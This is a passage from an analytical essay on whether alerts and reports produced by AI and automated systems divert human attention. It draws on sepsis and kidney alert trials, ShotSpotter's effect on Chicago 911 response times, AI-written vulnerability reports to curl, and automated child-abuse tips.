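Accuracy studies can't show whether patients are better off. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis alerts measured real-world outcomes. The results of those 3 studies and a few other trials are mixed but mostly favorable.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two randomized trials in which alerts sped up treatment. In one, with 598 emergency patients, a sepsis warning that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time between arrival and antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. In the second trial, at a Thai hospital, the share of sepsis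 patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1 to 68.4 percent. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial that switched on septic-shock alerts at different sites in random order and found no material effect. In that trial, 39.0 percent of patients received the recommended early treatment in one condition and 38.9 percent in the other.

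The best-known favorable result comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a rival to Epic's model. TREWS monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower among sepsis patients whose alerts doctors acted on within three hours than among those whose alerts they didn't act on that quickly. Nobody randomized how quickly doctors responded, though, and slow responses may partly reflect an overloaded ward, where doctors may also have no time for the patient's other problems.

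All four comparisons measure outcomes only in patients who had sepsis or were at risk of septic shock. If a nurse leaves someone with chest pain to check a false sepsis alert, the results don't include any harm to the person with chest pain. The trials therefore support the view that alerts can help the patients they target even when many are false, but they can't measure what other patients lose when staff respond to alerts.

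A hospital can also decide in advance who will respond to an alert. The review that describes the septic-shock trial also describes a study of patients who scored just above or just below the alert threshold on a deterioration index. These two groups should be nearly identical, so any difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. Each alert prompted a nurse and a doctor to meet briefly about the patient, and the share of patients who needed more intensive care was 10.4 percentage points lower among those just above the threshold. The study suggests that an alert can be worth the interruption when a specific response follows it, though the benefit may not extend to patients far from the threshold.

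### AI triage in emergency departments

Nurses in emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, and AI can help by estimating who is likely to need critical care. In October 2026, Ashour, Sami and colleagues reported in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* that AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits but escalate 45 to 120 more patients who were not critically ill. In a department with 200 visits a day, that would mean about one to two and a half extra false alarms a day, and one more critically ill patient recognized every one to four days.

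If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, and likewise the high ends, there are three or four extra false alarms for each additional patient caught. On those figures, most people would accept the trade-off for a critical illness.

But these numbers come from a calculation rather than from observations in an emergency department. After reviewing 27 studies, Ashour and colleagues applied some of the published hit rates and false-positive rates to a hypothetical group of 10,000 visits. Where a study did not report how common critical illness was, they usually assumed 5 to 10 percent. They also assumed that each false alarm adds the same amount of work, whereas in a crowded department each one lengthens the queue by more than the last, as the queueing formula in an earlier section showed. The underlying evidence is also weak. Of 14 studies of prediction models, they judged only one to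 have a low risk of bias, and the only randomized trial in the review tested remote triage instead of AI.

A randomized trial published in February 2026, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), reported much larger benefits. It assigned 18,000 adults at a busy emergency department to AI-supported triage or one of two standard methods. Compared with the Manchester Triage System, one of the standard methods, AI-supported triage reduced the odds of dying in the department by 61 percent and the share of patients with complications from 10.3 to 4.4 percent. These effects are surprisingly large, given that the trial changed how staff sorted patients but not how they treated them. The trial has a single author and needs repeating elsewhere before hospitals rely on its figures.

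### Kidney alerts that were nearly always right

The most informative trial for the claim tested an alert that was almost never wrong. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects about 15 percent of hospital patients, causes no obvious symptoms and often goes unrecorded. Doctors detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) programmed the record system at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to detect this rise with a fixed rule.

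When a clinician opened the record of a patient who met the rule, the system randomly assigned the patient to the alert group or to usual care. For patients in the alert group, a pop-up appeared each time someone authorized to write orders opened the record. It reported the kidney injury and linked to suggested tests. Clicking to agree or disagree silenced it for that person for 48 hours. For the other patients, the system logged the same alerts without showing them. The trial enrolled 6,030 patients between March 2018 and December 2019, and they generated 226,316 alerts, including those not shown.

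Only 11 of the 6,030 patients were wrongly identified as having a kidney injury, because of laboratory errors. The trial therefore provides little evidence about wrong alerts. It mainly tests what happens when software interrupts a doctor with accurate information that may not be useful. Many doctors already knew about the injury, since they recorded it for 63 percent of patients in usual care.

The alerts took up doctors' attention and changed what they did, but only slightly. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4 percent of patients in the alert group and 34.8 percent in usual care, and urine tests for 17.0 and 14.9 percent. They recorded the kidney injury for 70 percent of the alert group and 63 percent of the usual-care group. These changes did not improve patients' health overall, as measured by the main outcome, which combined death, dialysis and worsening kidney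 injury within 14 days.

| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Death, dialysis or worsening injury, all hospitals | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Deaths, all hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Deaths, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Deaths, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients with alerts died, compared with 33 in usual care, in groups of almost the same size. Adjusted for how ill the patients were at the start, the risk of death was 58 percent higher with alerts, with a margin of error from 8 to 131 percent. The death rate in usual care matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier, so the gap was not due to unusually few deaths in usual care.

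There are still good reasons to be cautious about this finding. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching after seeing the results. Only 765 patients were in the non-teaching group. Because deaths were equal overall, any excess in one group of hospitals must be matched by a shortfall in the other. Taken at face value, the table implies that alerts caused about 27 deaths in the non-teaching hospitals and prevented about 27 in the others. Anyone who believes the first number should be able to explain the second, although the second could more easily be chance. Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis generating and say it is too early to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status.

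Wilson and colleagues also tested whether the harm came from alerts leading doctors to give too much fluid, or from alert fatigue. Accounting for fluids or for the number of other alerts should have shrunk the gap if either explanation was right, but neither adjustment did. They suggest that the alerts may have distracted doctors from more important care, which is the claim at issue here, but they had no measurement of distraction to test it.

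The trial's design also makes it hard to detect whether alerts about one patient harmed others by taking a doctor's time away from them. The system randomized patients, so the same doctors treated both groups. A patient harmed this way could easily have been in usual care, which would have made the alerts look better than they were. If distraction explains the extra deaths, the alerts must have drawn attention away from other problems in the same patient. A trial that switched alerts on for whole wards or hospitals would better detect harm to other patients.

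Other studies of kidney alerts fit the overall result better than the alarming one. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths but a lower risk that the injury would get worse. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) describes a later trial by Wilson's group, with more than 5,000 people, of an alert that appeared only for patients taking a drug that could harm their kidneys. Unlike the original pop-up, this alert pointed to something the doctor could do at once. Doctors stopped the drugs more often, and a subgroup of patients did better.

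### Mammograms before and after modern AI

In breast cancer screening, AI eventually reduced the demand on reviewers' attention, but early computer-aided detection added to it. The software marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, and radiologists looked at each mark in addition to reading the whole image. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) found that radiologists at US clinics called more women back for further tests after their clinics adopted such software, without a clear increase in the number of cancers detected.

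In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, by contrast, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had already shown that using AI reduced reading work by 44 percent, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news service ecancer.

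In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest, which produced most of the saving. The 44 percent reduction in readings means that each mammogram was read about 1.1 times on average instead of twice.

Under this arrangement, the software's false alarms added little work. When it gave a healthy woman a high score, her mammogram got a second reading, which it would have had anyway under the old system, whereas a harmless spot marked by older software gave the radiologist something extra to check. The Swedish software also saved time whenever it gave a low score, and it gave far more low scores than high ones because the great majority of women screened are healthy. Radiologists still decided whom to recall, so they could stop a false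 alarm before it led to further tests.

Such a design risks giving a cancer with a low score one reader instead of two. If that had happened often, more cancers should have appeared between screenings, but the trial found no sign of an increase. The software was also nearly two decades newer than the kind Fenton studied, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of better detection from that of better organization. Clinics in the United States usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no routine second reading to give up. They could save as much time only by letting software clear some mammograms without a radiologist, which the Swedish trial did not test.

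## A natural experiment with gunshot alerts and emergency calls in Chicago

The sepsis and kidney trials followed the patients the alerts were about, so they could easily miss harm to anyone else. Police records make such harm easier to see, because a city logs the times of all its emergency calls, including those unrelated to the alerts. Between January 2017 and May 2018, Chicago installed ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in 12 of its 22 police districts. This created a natural experiment, in which researchers don't control who receives a treatment or when.

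*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) uses this natural experiment to estimate how the handling of other 911 calls changed once officers also had to respond to gunshot alerts. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22 percent longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13 percent later, and an arrest was 9 percent less likely. This is direct evidence for the second link in the claim, that attention given to alerts is taken from other things.

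### From a bang to a patrol car

ShotSpotter's microphones sit on streetlights and buildings. When they pick up a bang, software locates it and a machine-learning model classifies whether it sounds like gunfire. Staff at SoundThinking, the company that sells the system, then listen to the recording and discard sounds they consider harmless. The police receive the rest as alerts, with a location and the number of shots. Chicago's dispatchers gave each alert the same priority as a 911 call about an imminent threat to life, and officers had to search within 25 meters of the spot for victims, witnesses and evidence.

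ShotSpotter is therefore an AI advisor, and both SoundThinking's staff and the officers who drive to the scene review its alerts. The company advertises 97 percent accuracy and a false-positive rate of about 0.5 percent, but Topper and Ferrazares (2024) noted in a draft of their study that nobody had tested these figures independently.

Once all 12 districts had the system, officers responded to about 70 alerts a day, which roughly doubled the number of gunfire reports they attended. They spent an average of 20 minutes at each scene. Later records show that more than three officers usually went, so the alerts took about 75 officer-hours a day. If one officer had gone each time, the total would have been 23 hours.

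### Comparing changes between districts

Topper and Ferrazares used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in districts that got ShotSpotter with the change elsewhere. If response times rose by 90 seconds in a district that got sensors and by 30 seconds elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 60 seconds. Comparing Chicago only before and after ShotSpotter would mix the system's effect with everything else that changed in the city. Comparing only districts with and without it would also mislead, because the city gave it first to the districts with the most gun violence. Because the sensors arrived on different dates, districts still waiting for them could also serve as a comparison for those that already had them.

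The draft covers about 3.6 million top-priority 911 calls from 2016 to 2022. Its main equation is

response time = β × ShotSpotter + district + date + hour + call type + error

where ShotSpotter is 1 if the district has the system on that day and 0 if not, and β is the number of seconds it adds. The other terms allow for lasting differences between districts, citywide changes from day to day, the time of day and the kind of emergency.

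| Top-priority 911 calls (2024 draft) | Average | Change with ShotSpotter | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a dispatcher sends an officer | 4.7 minutes | +64 seconds (23%) | 20 to 108 seconds |
| Time until an officer arrives | 12.8 minutes | +103 seconds (13%) | 47 to 160 seconds |
| Calls that end in an arrest | 2.5% | −0.23 percentage points (9%) | −0.10 to −0.36 points |

These figures include calls about gunfire, which is probably why the dispatch delay differs slightly from the published 22 percent. Most of the delay came while the dispatcher was looking for a free officer. Officers also reported slightly more often that they found nobody at the scene, as one would expect if they arrived too late.

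### Longer delays when officers were scarce

With ShotSpotter, dispatch took 85 seconds longer and arrival 138 seconds longer on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, compared with 35 and 60 seconds longer on better-staffed days. Arrival times hardly changed with ShotSpotter between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when alerts were least common, but rose by almost three minutes between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m.

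The delay was longer when fewer officers were working, which suggests that the cause was a shortage of officers free to attend to calls. If ShotSpotter had merely changed how dispatchers recorded times, the delay should have been about the same however many officers were working. Similarly, extra scans delay patients much more when the radiologist is already busy.

But any other demand on officers' time could produce the same pattern. Topper and Ferrazares therefore also compared days with more and fewer alerts within districts that already had the system. Each additional alert was associated with a 6-second increase in that day's average dispatch time and an 8-second increase in arrival time. At the usual six alerts a day per district, that comes to about 37 and 48 seconds, or roughly half of the full effect. These estimates may still be too high, because a day with a lot of gunfire probably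 brings other trouble that keeps the police busy.

City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) questions whether alerts could have a large effect. In 2024, Chicago's police received 30,000 to 50,000 top-priority calls a month, but only 2,000 to 3,000 alerts without a matching 911 call. The draft's own numbers strengthen this objection. Officers in the 12 districts worked a combined total of roughly 15,000 hours a day, so 75 hours is about half a percent of their time. Yet Topper and Ferrazares calculate that the city would need 36 percent more officers to eliminate the arrival delay.

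Such a small loss of time could cause such a long delay only if very few of those officers were free to take urgent calls when an alert came in. That is possible, since alerts cluster in the evening and at night, each one occupies several officers at once, and the 20 minutes don't include the drive. But the evidence that alerts slowed other calls is stronger than the evidence about the length of the delay.

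### Missing arrival times and common trends

About 45 percent of the arrival times are missing because officers didn't tell the dispatcher they had arrived. After ShotSpotter was introduced, that share rose by about four percentage points, with larger increases on short-staffed days. If rushed officers were more likely to forget, the missing arrivals may have been the slowest, and the true delay would be longer than the estimate. Dispatch times are complete, and the dispatch delay was about the same whether or not the arrival time was missing. The estimate of a one-minute delay in dispatch is therefore more reliable than the estimate of a two-minute delay in arrival.

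Difference-in-differences also assumes that without ShotSpotter, response times in the 12 districts would have changed as they did elsewhere. Topper and Ferrazares found no visible divergence in the year before installation. Their results held when they left out 2020 or any single district. They still found the delays after accounting for new police command centers, which had opened in the same districts an average of 73 days before ShotSpotter.

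Two other results make it less certain that ShotSpotter caused the delays. First, the delays took several months to appear. Topper and Ferrazares attribute this partly to the growing number of alerts and partly to the rise in violence from 2020, but if violence rose more in the ShotSpotter districts, police there would have slowed down even without the alerts. Second, when they left out the ten districts that never got sensors, the estimates stayed positive but were no longer clearly different from zero. They attribute this to the smaller sample, which is plausible, but the remaining districts were also the most similar to one another.

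### True and false alerts together

Nobody knows how many of Chicago's alerts were false. Topper and Ferrazares could not check, so their study measures the combined effect of all the alerts. A correct alert about a shot that hit nobody also takes officers away from other calls, and the measured delay would be the same even if every alert had been correct.

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a group critical of the technology, reports that police found no evidence of a gun crime after more than 90 percent of alerts, citing a 2021 review by Chicago's Inspector General. Some of those alerts may still have been for real gunfire, because a shooter can leave before the police arrive and officers can miss a shell casing in the dark. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (Cook and Soliman, 2024) counted both alerts and 911 calls during a one-year trial in part of Durham,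 North Carolina.

| Source of the gunfire report | Reports | Police confirmed a shooting | Someone was shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 (9%) | 2 |
| 911 only | 408 | 113 (28%) | 26 |
| Both | 214 | 96 (45%) | 24 |

Most 911 calls about gunfire also led to nothing officers could confirm, so an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily a false alarm. ShotSpotter led the police to 73 shootings that nobody had reported, and officers made six arrests connected with them. But residents called 911 about 50 of the 52 shootings in which someone was hit. ShotSpotter raised no alert for half of those 52, in three cases because the company's staff mistook a real gunshot for something else.

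A field experiment in Philadelphia comes closer to isolating unproductive alerts. Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* that researchers assigned gunshot sensors to 17 camera sites and compared them with 17 others. Over eight months, police responses to gunfire near the sensors rose by 259 percent, with no significant increase in confirmed gun crimes. The sensors came from a different company than ShotSpotter, whose human check may remove some false alarms.

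The third link, that the diverted attention would have prevented harm, is harder to establish. In Chicago, the drop in arrests works out to a little under two a day across the 12 districts. About 2.2 percent of alerts led to an arrest, or roughly one and a half arrests a day, so the alerts may have led to nearly as many arrests as were lost, though not necessarily equally important ones. Police also took about a minute longer to reach medical emergencies, where ambulance crews sometimes have to wait for them before treating anyone. Topper and Ferrazares cite research linking each extra minute of response time to 8 to 17 percent more deaths, but they did not measure deaths among these patients.

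### Faster response to gunfire

Supporters of ShotSpotter point out that it gets police to shootings sooner. In Kansas City, Piza and colleagues used location data from patrol cars to measure how long officers took to reach the scene once their car came within 500 meters. Officers took 267 seconds when responding to a gunshot alert and 391 seconds when responding to a 911 call about shots fired. These times leave out the wait for a free officer. By the same measure, the difference in Chicago was only 10 seconds.

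Cook and Soliman included the wait in their response times. In the part of Durham with sensors, the median response time to confirmed shootings reported to 911 fell by 130 seconds. It fell by 56 seconds in the rest of the city, where dispatchers had also started giving gunfire a higher priority. They estimate that ShotSpotter accounted for the 74-second difference. They found no sign that quicker arrival led to more arrests or evidence.

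These findings are compatible with the Chicago result, because officers who give more attention to gunfire can reach shootings faster and other emergencies more slowly. Cook and Soliman considered that delay but judged it small because the extra alerts increased calls at the same priority by only about 2 percent citywide. The burden was heavier in Chicago, where six alerts a day added nearly a tenth to a typical district's top-priority calls. Cook and Soliman also say, without giving reasons, that they do not endorse Topper and Ferrazares' findings.

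Faster response could save lives. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites an estimate by the University of Chicago Crime Lab that ShotSpotter saved about 85 gunshot victims a year in Chicago. The Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of district boundaries and found that the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower where the system was in use. It put the chance that the system really saved that many at only about three in four. In Camden, New Jersey, police and ambulances also responded faster after alerts, but a study that Piza and colleagues review found no significant difference in deaths. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) found that the system had no effect on the number of fatal or non-fatal shootings, although police recovered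 more guns.

Results from Detroit are mixed. In *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, Davis et al. compared areas that got ShotSpotter in March 2021 with areas that got it in October 2022. Gunshot-related calls for service rose by 322 percent, but police travel times did not change significantly. This is consistent with the Chicago results because travel time excludes the search for a free officer, which accounted for most of the delay in Chicago. Other top-priority calls in Detroit fell by 10.4 percent, which would have eased the load on officers.

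Residents may also call 911 less often once they know that sensors detect gunshots. A University of Michigan brief (2026) cites an estimate that ShotSpotter reduced Detroit's weekly 911 calls about gunshots by 42.1 percent. An alert that replaces a call someone would have made takes up no extra attention.

### After Chicago turned the sensors off

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024, which allowed a test of the effect of removing the alerts. If alerts had been delaying other calls, response times should have improved most where the sensors had been. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, a map published in May 2026, compares response times for top-priority calls other than gunshot reports in the six months before and after the shutdown. Police arrived 4.2 minutes sooner after the shutdown in beats (small patrol areas) where sensors had been installed,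 about twice the improvement elsewhere.

SoundThinking objected that this compared a spring and summer with a fall and winter, when there is less crime. It also pointed out that about two of the 4.2 minutes reflect a citywide improvement, that the beats without sensors already had much less gunfire, and that the largest differences appeared only in December. These are good reasons to reject the 4.2-minute figure as an estimate of ShotSpotter's effect. SoundThinking also objected to leaving out gunshot calls. That would be a serious flaw in an overall evaluation of the system, but it makes sense when testing whether alerts delay the response to other emergencies.

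The map's website also compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which largely removes seasonal effects. SoundThinking had said that a year-over-year comparison would show almost no effect, but response times fell by 2.36 minutes where there had been sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference of about 76 seconds is close to the 103-second arrival delay that Topper and Ferrazares estimated for the sensors' introduction. However, the UChicago Justice Project gives no margin of error, and violent crime fell by 11.3 percent in the beats that had lost their sensors, which would have left officers with more time for other calls even if the alerts had continued.

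## What recipients of machine-made reports have recorded

The Chicago researchers could measure delays to other emergency calls but could not tell which gunshot alerts were false. Programmers who receive vulnerability reports check each one, so they know how many were wrong, but they seldom record what they would otherwise have done. The fullest public account comes from curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, which has roughly 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Police officers who receive machine-made tips about child abuse describe a similar burden, some of them under oath. Both groups provide direct evidence that wrong outputs take up attention, and some evidence that other work gets less of it.

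### An invented exploit

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full time, estimates that one in six security reports used to describe a real vulnerability. By early 2026 the rate had fallen to one in 20 or 30, he said in a conference talk that Brockmeier reported. The May 2025 report about a function that does not exist in curl's code described no real vulnerability.

The report's sender claimed to have found a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. HTTP/3 can run many transfers over one connection, and the supposed attack relied on transfers that depended on each other in a loop. The report named a version of curl as affected and included code to demonstrate the attack, a description of the test system, and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails.

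A reviewer checking this has to work out what the attack is supposed to do, build the test system, run the code and compare the result with the debugger output. Stenberg eventually found that the function did not exist and the debugging session was fake. He said he was inexperienced with such reports at the time and spent far longer on this one than he should have.

A reviewer could have settled the matter in minutes by first searching the code for the function, but had little reason to start there, because until recently hardly anyone would have bothered to fake a debugging log for code that didn't exist. Detail used to help maintainers pick out serious reports because it was a fair sign that the sender had done some work. Now that people can generate it with a language model with almost no effort, it makes maintainers slower to reject bad reports.

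Senders also had a financial reason to submit reports even when a reward was unlikely. Curl paid $500 for a minor vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg thinks this is why senders labeled every report critical. Even if only one report in 20 earned the minimum, the average reward would be $25 per report for very little effort. The team asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning senders failed because they could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

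### Better reports and more work

From March 2026, the invented reports almost disappeared. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 percent, about the same as in 2024. Nearly every report still showed signs of AI.

In *New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, Stenberg attributes the change mostly to better AI tools, because many other projects had seen it too. The maintainers of three of those projects, glibc, Vim and Node.js, agreed. Ending the payments may also have helped, but it probably wasn't the main reason.

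The pressure on the team grew despite the improvement, which suggests that false alarms were not the whole problem. Stenberg writes in *The pressure* that by May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The table converts these rates into approximate yearly totals and, as a simplification, applies the figure of one in 20 to the whole of 2025.

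| Period | Reports a year at that rate | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 80 | 15–16% | 12 | 68 |
| 2025 | 180 | 5% | 9 | 171 |
| Spring 2026 | 365 | 15–16% | 57 | 308 |

Between 2025 and spring 2026, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities tripled, but the number that did not still rose by about 80 percent because so many more reports arrived. The number of real ones rose about sixfold, and those take the most work because somebody has to patch the flaw, find out which version of curl introduced it, write a public advisory and discuss all of this with the person who reported it. In mid-June, 18 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, and the team expected to publish more than 70 during the year, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

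False alarms were therefore only part of curl's overload. A team that can barely keep up with true reports loses more from each false one, as the queueing formula predicts, but even without any false reports, curl's team would have had far more work than in 2024. Stenberg was already working about 50 hours a week before the surge. He wrote that he now spent almost all his time on security reports and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

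Accurate reports can also be slow to read. Stenberg complains that AI-written ones run to hundreds of lines and explain the same thing several times. A commenter on *The pressure*, who had worked on the Linux kernel's guidance for reporting flaws, added that such reports are hard to put off because they begin with frightening consequences. Readers must then work through four or five layers of conditions to learn whether those consequences could happen.

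### Real bugs with the wrong label

Whether a report is a false alarm depends on what it is supposed to warn about. On November 5, 2026, curl received a single email with 45 vulnerability reports from an Anthropic scanning service that the curl team had asked to join. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

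Of these reports, 91 percent identified a real bug, but only 11 percent identified a real security vulnerability. A June review by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, who probably used OpenAI's models, similarly produced one confirmed vulnerability among 22 issues. Most of the others were ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

The curl project handles security reports before almost everything else, so the label on a report affects how much attention it takes from other work. An ordinary bug can wait, but one reported as a vulnerability goes to the front of the queue until somebody shows that it doesn't belong there. A false vulnerability report diverts attention much as a healthy scan does when triage software flags it as urgent. Such reports also undermine ranking by risk, which is useless when most senders exaggerate.

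The 11 percent figure is not directly comparable with the 15 or 16 percent from the spring. It is lower partly because, by November, curl's maintainers had started to reject flaws they would once have accepted as minor vulnerabilities.

### A month without vulnerability reports

The curl team closed its reporting channel for all of July 2026, which provides a rough test of the second link. According to Stenberg, the maintainers felt relieved within days. They reviewed features others had proposed, returned to neglected parts of the code and filled gaps in the documentation. Several also took time off, and the queue of ordinary issues grew.

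Vulnerability reports had clearly been taking time away from other things. But much of that time would have gone to features, documentation and rest, and a late feature does not usually endanger anyone. Attention to neglected code may prevent future flaws, and rested maintainers may be less likely to quit, but a one-month pause is too short to show either effect.

The pause may itself have reduced safety, because it also kept out true reports. The first release after it fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl, half the number waiting in mid-June. The next release, only six weeks later in October, fixed 22, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Some flaws that people would have reported in July may therefore have stayed open until autumn. When reporting resumed, Stenberg said it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything, but he would be surprised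 if they had.

The October release fixed the first flaw since 2023 that the team rated high severity. A malicious server could exploit it to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file, but only if several unlikely conditions held. An Anthropic employee reported the flaw on September 15. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks.

This is evidence against the fear that recipients will overlook the most serious reports when they receive too many. However, this report was unusually good. It included a complete test system that reproduced the attack, and Stenberg recommended it to his readers. A clumsy report of an equally serious flaw, from a stranger without a working demonstration, might have taken longer to get attention.

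### Giving up secrecy for minor flaws

Software projects usually keep a vulnerability secret until they have released a fix. On October 26, curl stopped doing this for flaws of low or medium severity, which people now report in public. Stenberg says the volume of reports was the only reason. The team could quickly classify more than 90 percent of submissions as below high severity, and it hoped that outsiders would help assess and fix them. He expects more people to share the work but does not expect each report to take less of it.

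The change also gives attackers more time to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but says the team saw no way around it. His account comes closer than anything else in curl's records to supporting the third link, because reviewers who ran short of attention knowingly gave up a protection. The added danger is probably small, since the policy excludes serious flaws. True reports also contributed to the shortage, along with false ones.

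Secrecy may also have been losing its value. Willy Tarreau maintains HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers. In a LinkedIn discussion that Stenberg started and Elektroniktidningen quoted, he argued that keeping a flaw secret is pointless when widely available tools can find it, because somebody else may publish it the next day.

The curl team can reject weak reports more firmly, but that also takes time. In December 2025 it fixed a bug that affected only web addresses beginning with a dot, which the internet's normal naming system doesn't allow. The team decided that the bug did not deserve a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, the organization that settles such disputes. In February, May and June, MITRE asked the team to explain its decision, and then agreed with it.

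Accepting a trivial vulnerability instead would pass the work on to others. After each new entry in the catalogue, security teams around the world look for the affected software and update it. IT staff at a large American power company once called a meeting with Stenberg because their scanner had flagged an old copy of curl's code. Another program had installed that copy, so he couldn't update it for them.

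### How typical curl is

When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had seen more and better reports, people from 27 projects said yes, including Firefox, Python, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. He called the poll unscientific. The results also can't show how common the surge is, because he listed only the projects that confirmed it, and maintainers who had noticed nothing unusual had less reason to reply.

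Perhaps one in twenty reports to Log4j described a real problem, a rate similar to curl's at its worst. But Log4j's surge in reports appears to have come over the winter, just before the reports to curl began to improve. Both projects' low points are now out of date as descriptions of AI-written vulnerability reports.

### From a platform's software to a detective

Unlike vulnerability reports, reports of child sexual abuse are often mandatory. US law requires online platforms to report apparent abuse material they know about to the CyberTipline, which is run by a nonprofit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC tries to work out where the suspect or child is and makes the report available to the police there. In the United States, the report usually goes to one of the regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces.

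Eight companies sent more than 17 million reports of suspected online child exploitation in 2025, or 81 percent of the total, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). That implies a total of about 21 million. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent nearly 11 million. Platforms find much of what they report with software that recognizes known images or estimates whether a picture or conversation involves a child.

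The law sets far fewer rules about what a report must contain. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC testified that platforms may choose what information to provide, according to the legal news service MLex. Grassley (2026), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to NCMEC and quoted its finding that some reports contained too little information to show where the offense took place. An officer may therefore receive a correct report of a crime but be unable to identify a suspect.

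### Why an unopened file may need a warrant

The US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a Meta employee has already looked at a picture, an officer who looks at the same picture generally learns nothing the company didn't already know, so courts don't treat the officer's viewing as a new search. If only software has processed the file, the officer may be the first person to open it.

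In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one email attachment to a known abuse image, and no AOL employee opened the email. An NCMEC analyst then opened the email, the matched attachment and three others. A federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC counted as an arm of the government and that its analyst had searched further than AOL. Appeals courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has matched exactly, but the court that decided *Ackerman* covers New Mexico.

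Suppose that software at Meta flags a picture and the company sends it on without anyone looking at it. A New Mexico officer has to write a warrant application, and a judge has to read it, before the officer can find out whether the picture shows abuse. With most false alarms, a reviewer can glance at the evidence and move on.

Review by Meta's own staff would prevent much of this. At one minute per report, a purely illustrative figure, reviewing 11 million reports would take about 100 full-time employees. The work would be distressing and some reports would take far longer, but when the company doesn't do it, it leaves it to officers and judges who may have less capacity for it.

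### What New Mexico's investigators said about junk tips

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its platforms. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's Internet Crimes Against Children unit, testified in May 2026 that about 75 percent of Meta's tips for New Mexico required a warrant, a higher share than for any other platform, and that most of Meta's tips were "junk." The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) accepted that the tips burdened the police and the courts. An expert on child welfare also testified that the state's police lacked the resources to fully investigate all the reports they received.

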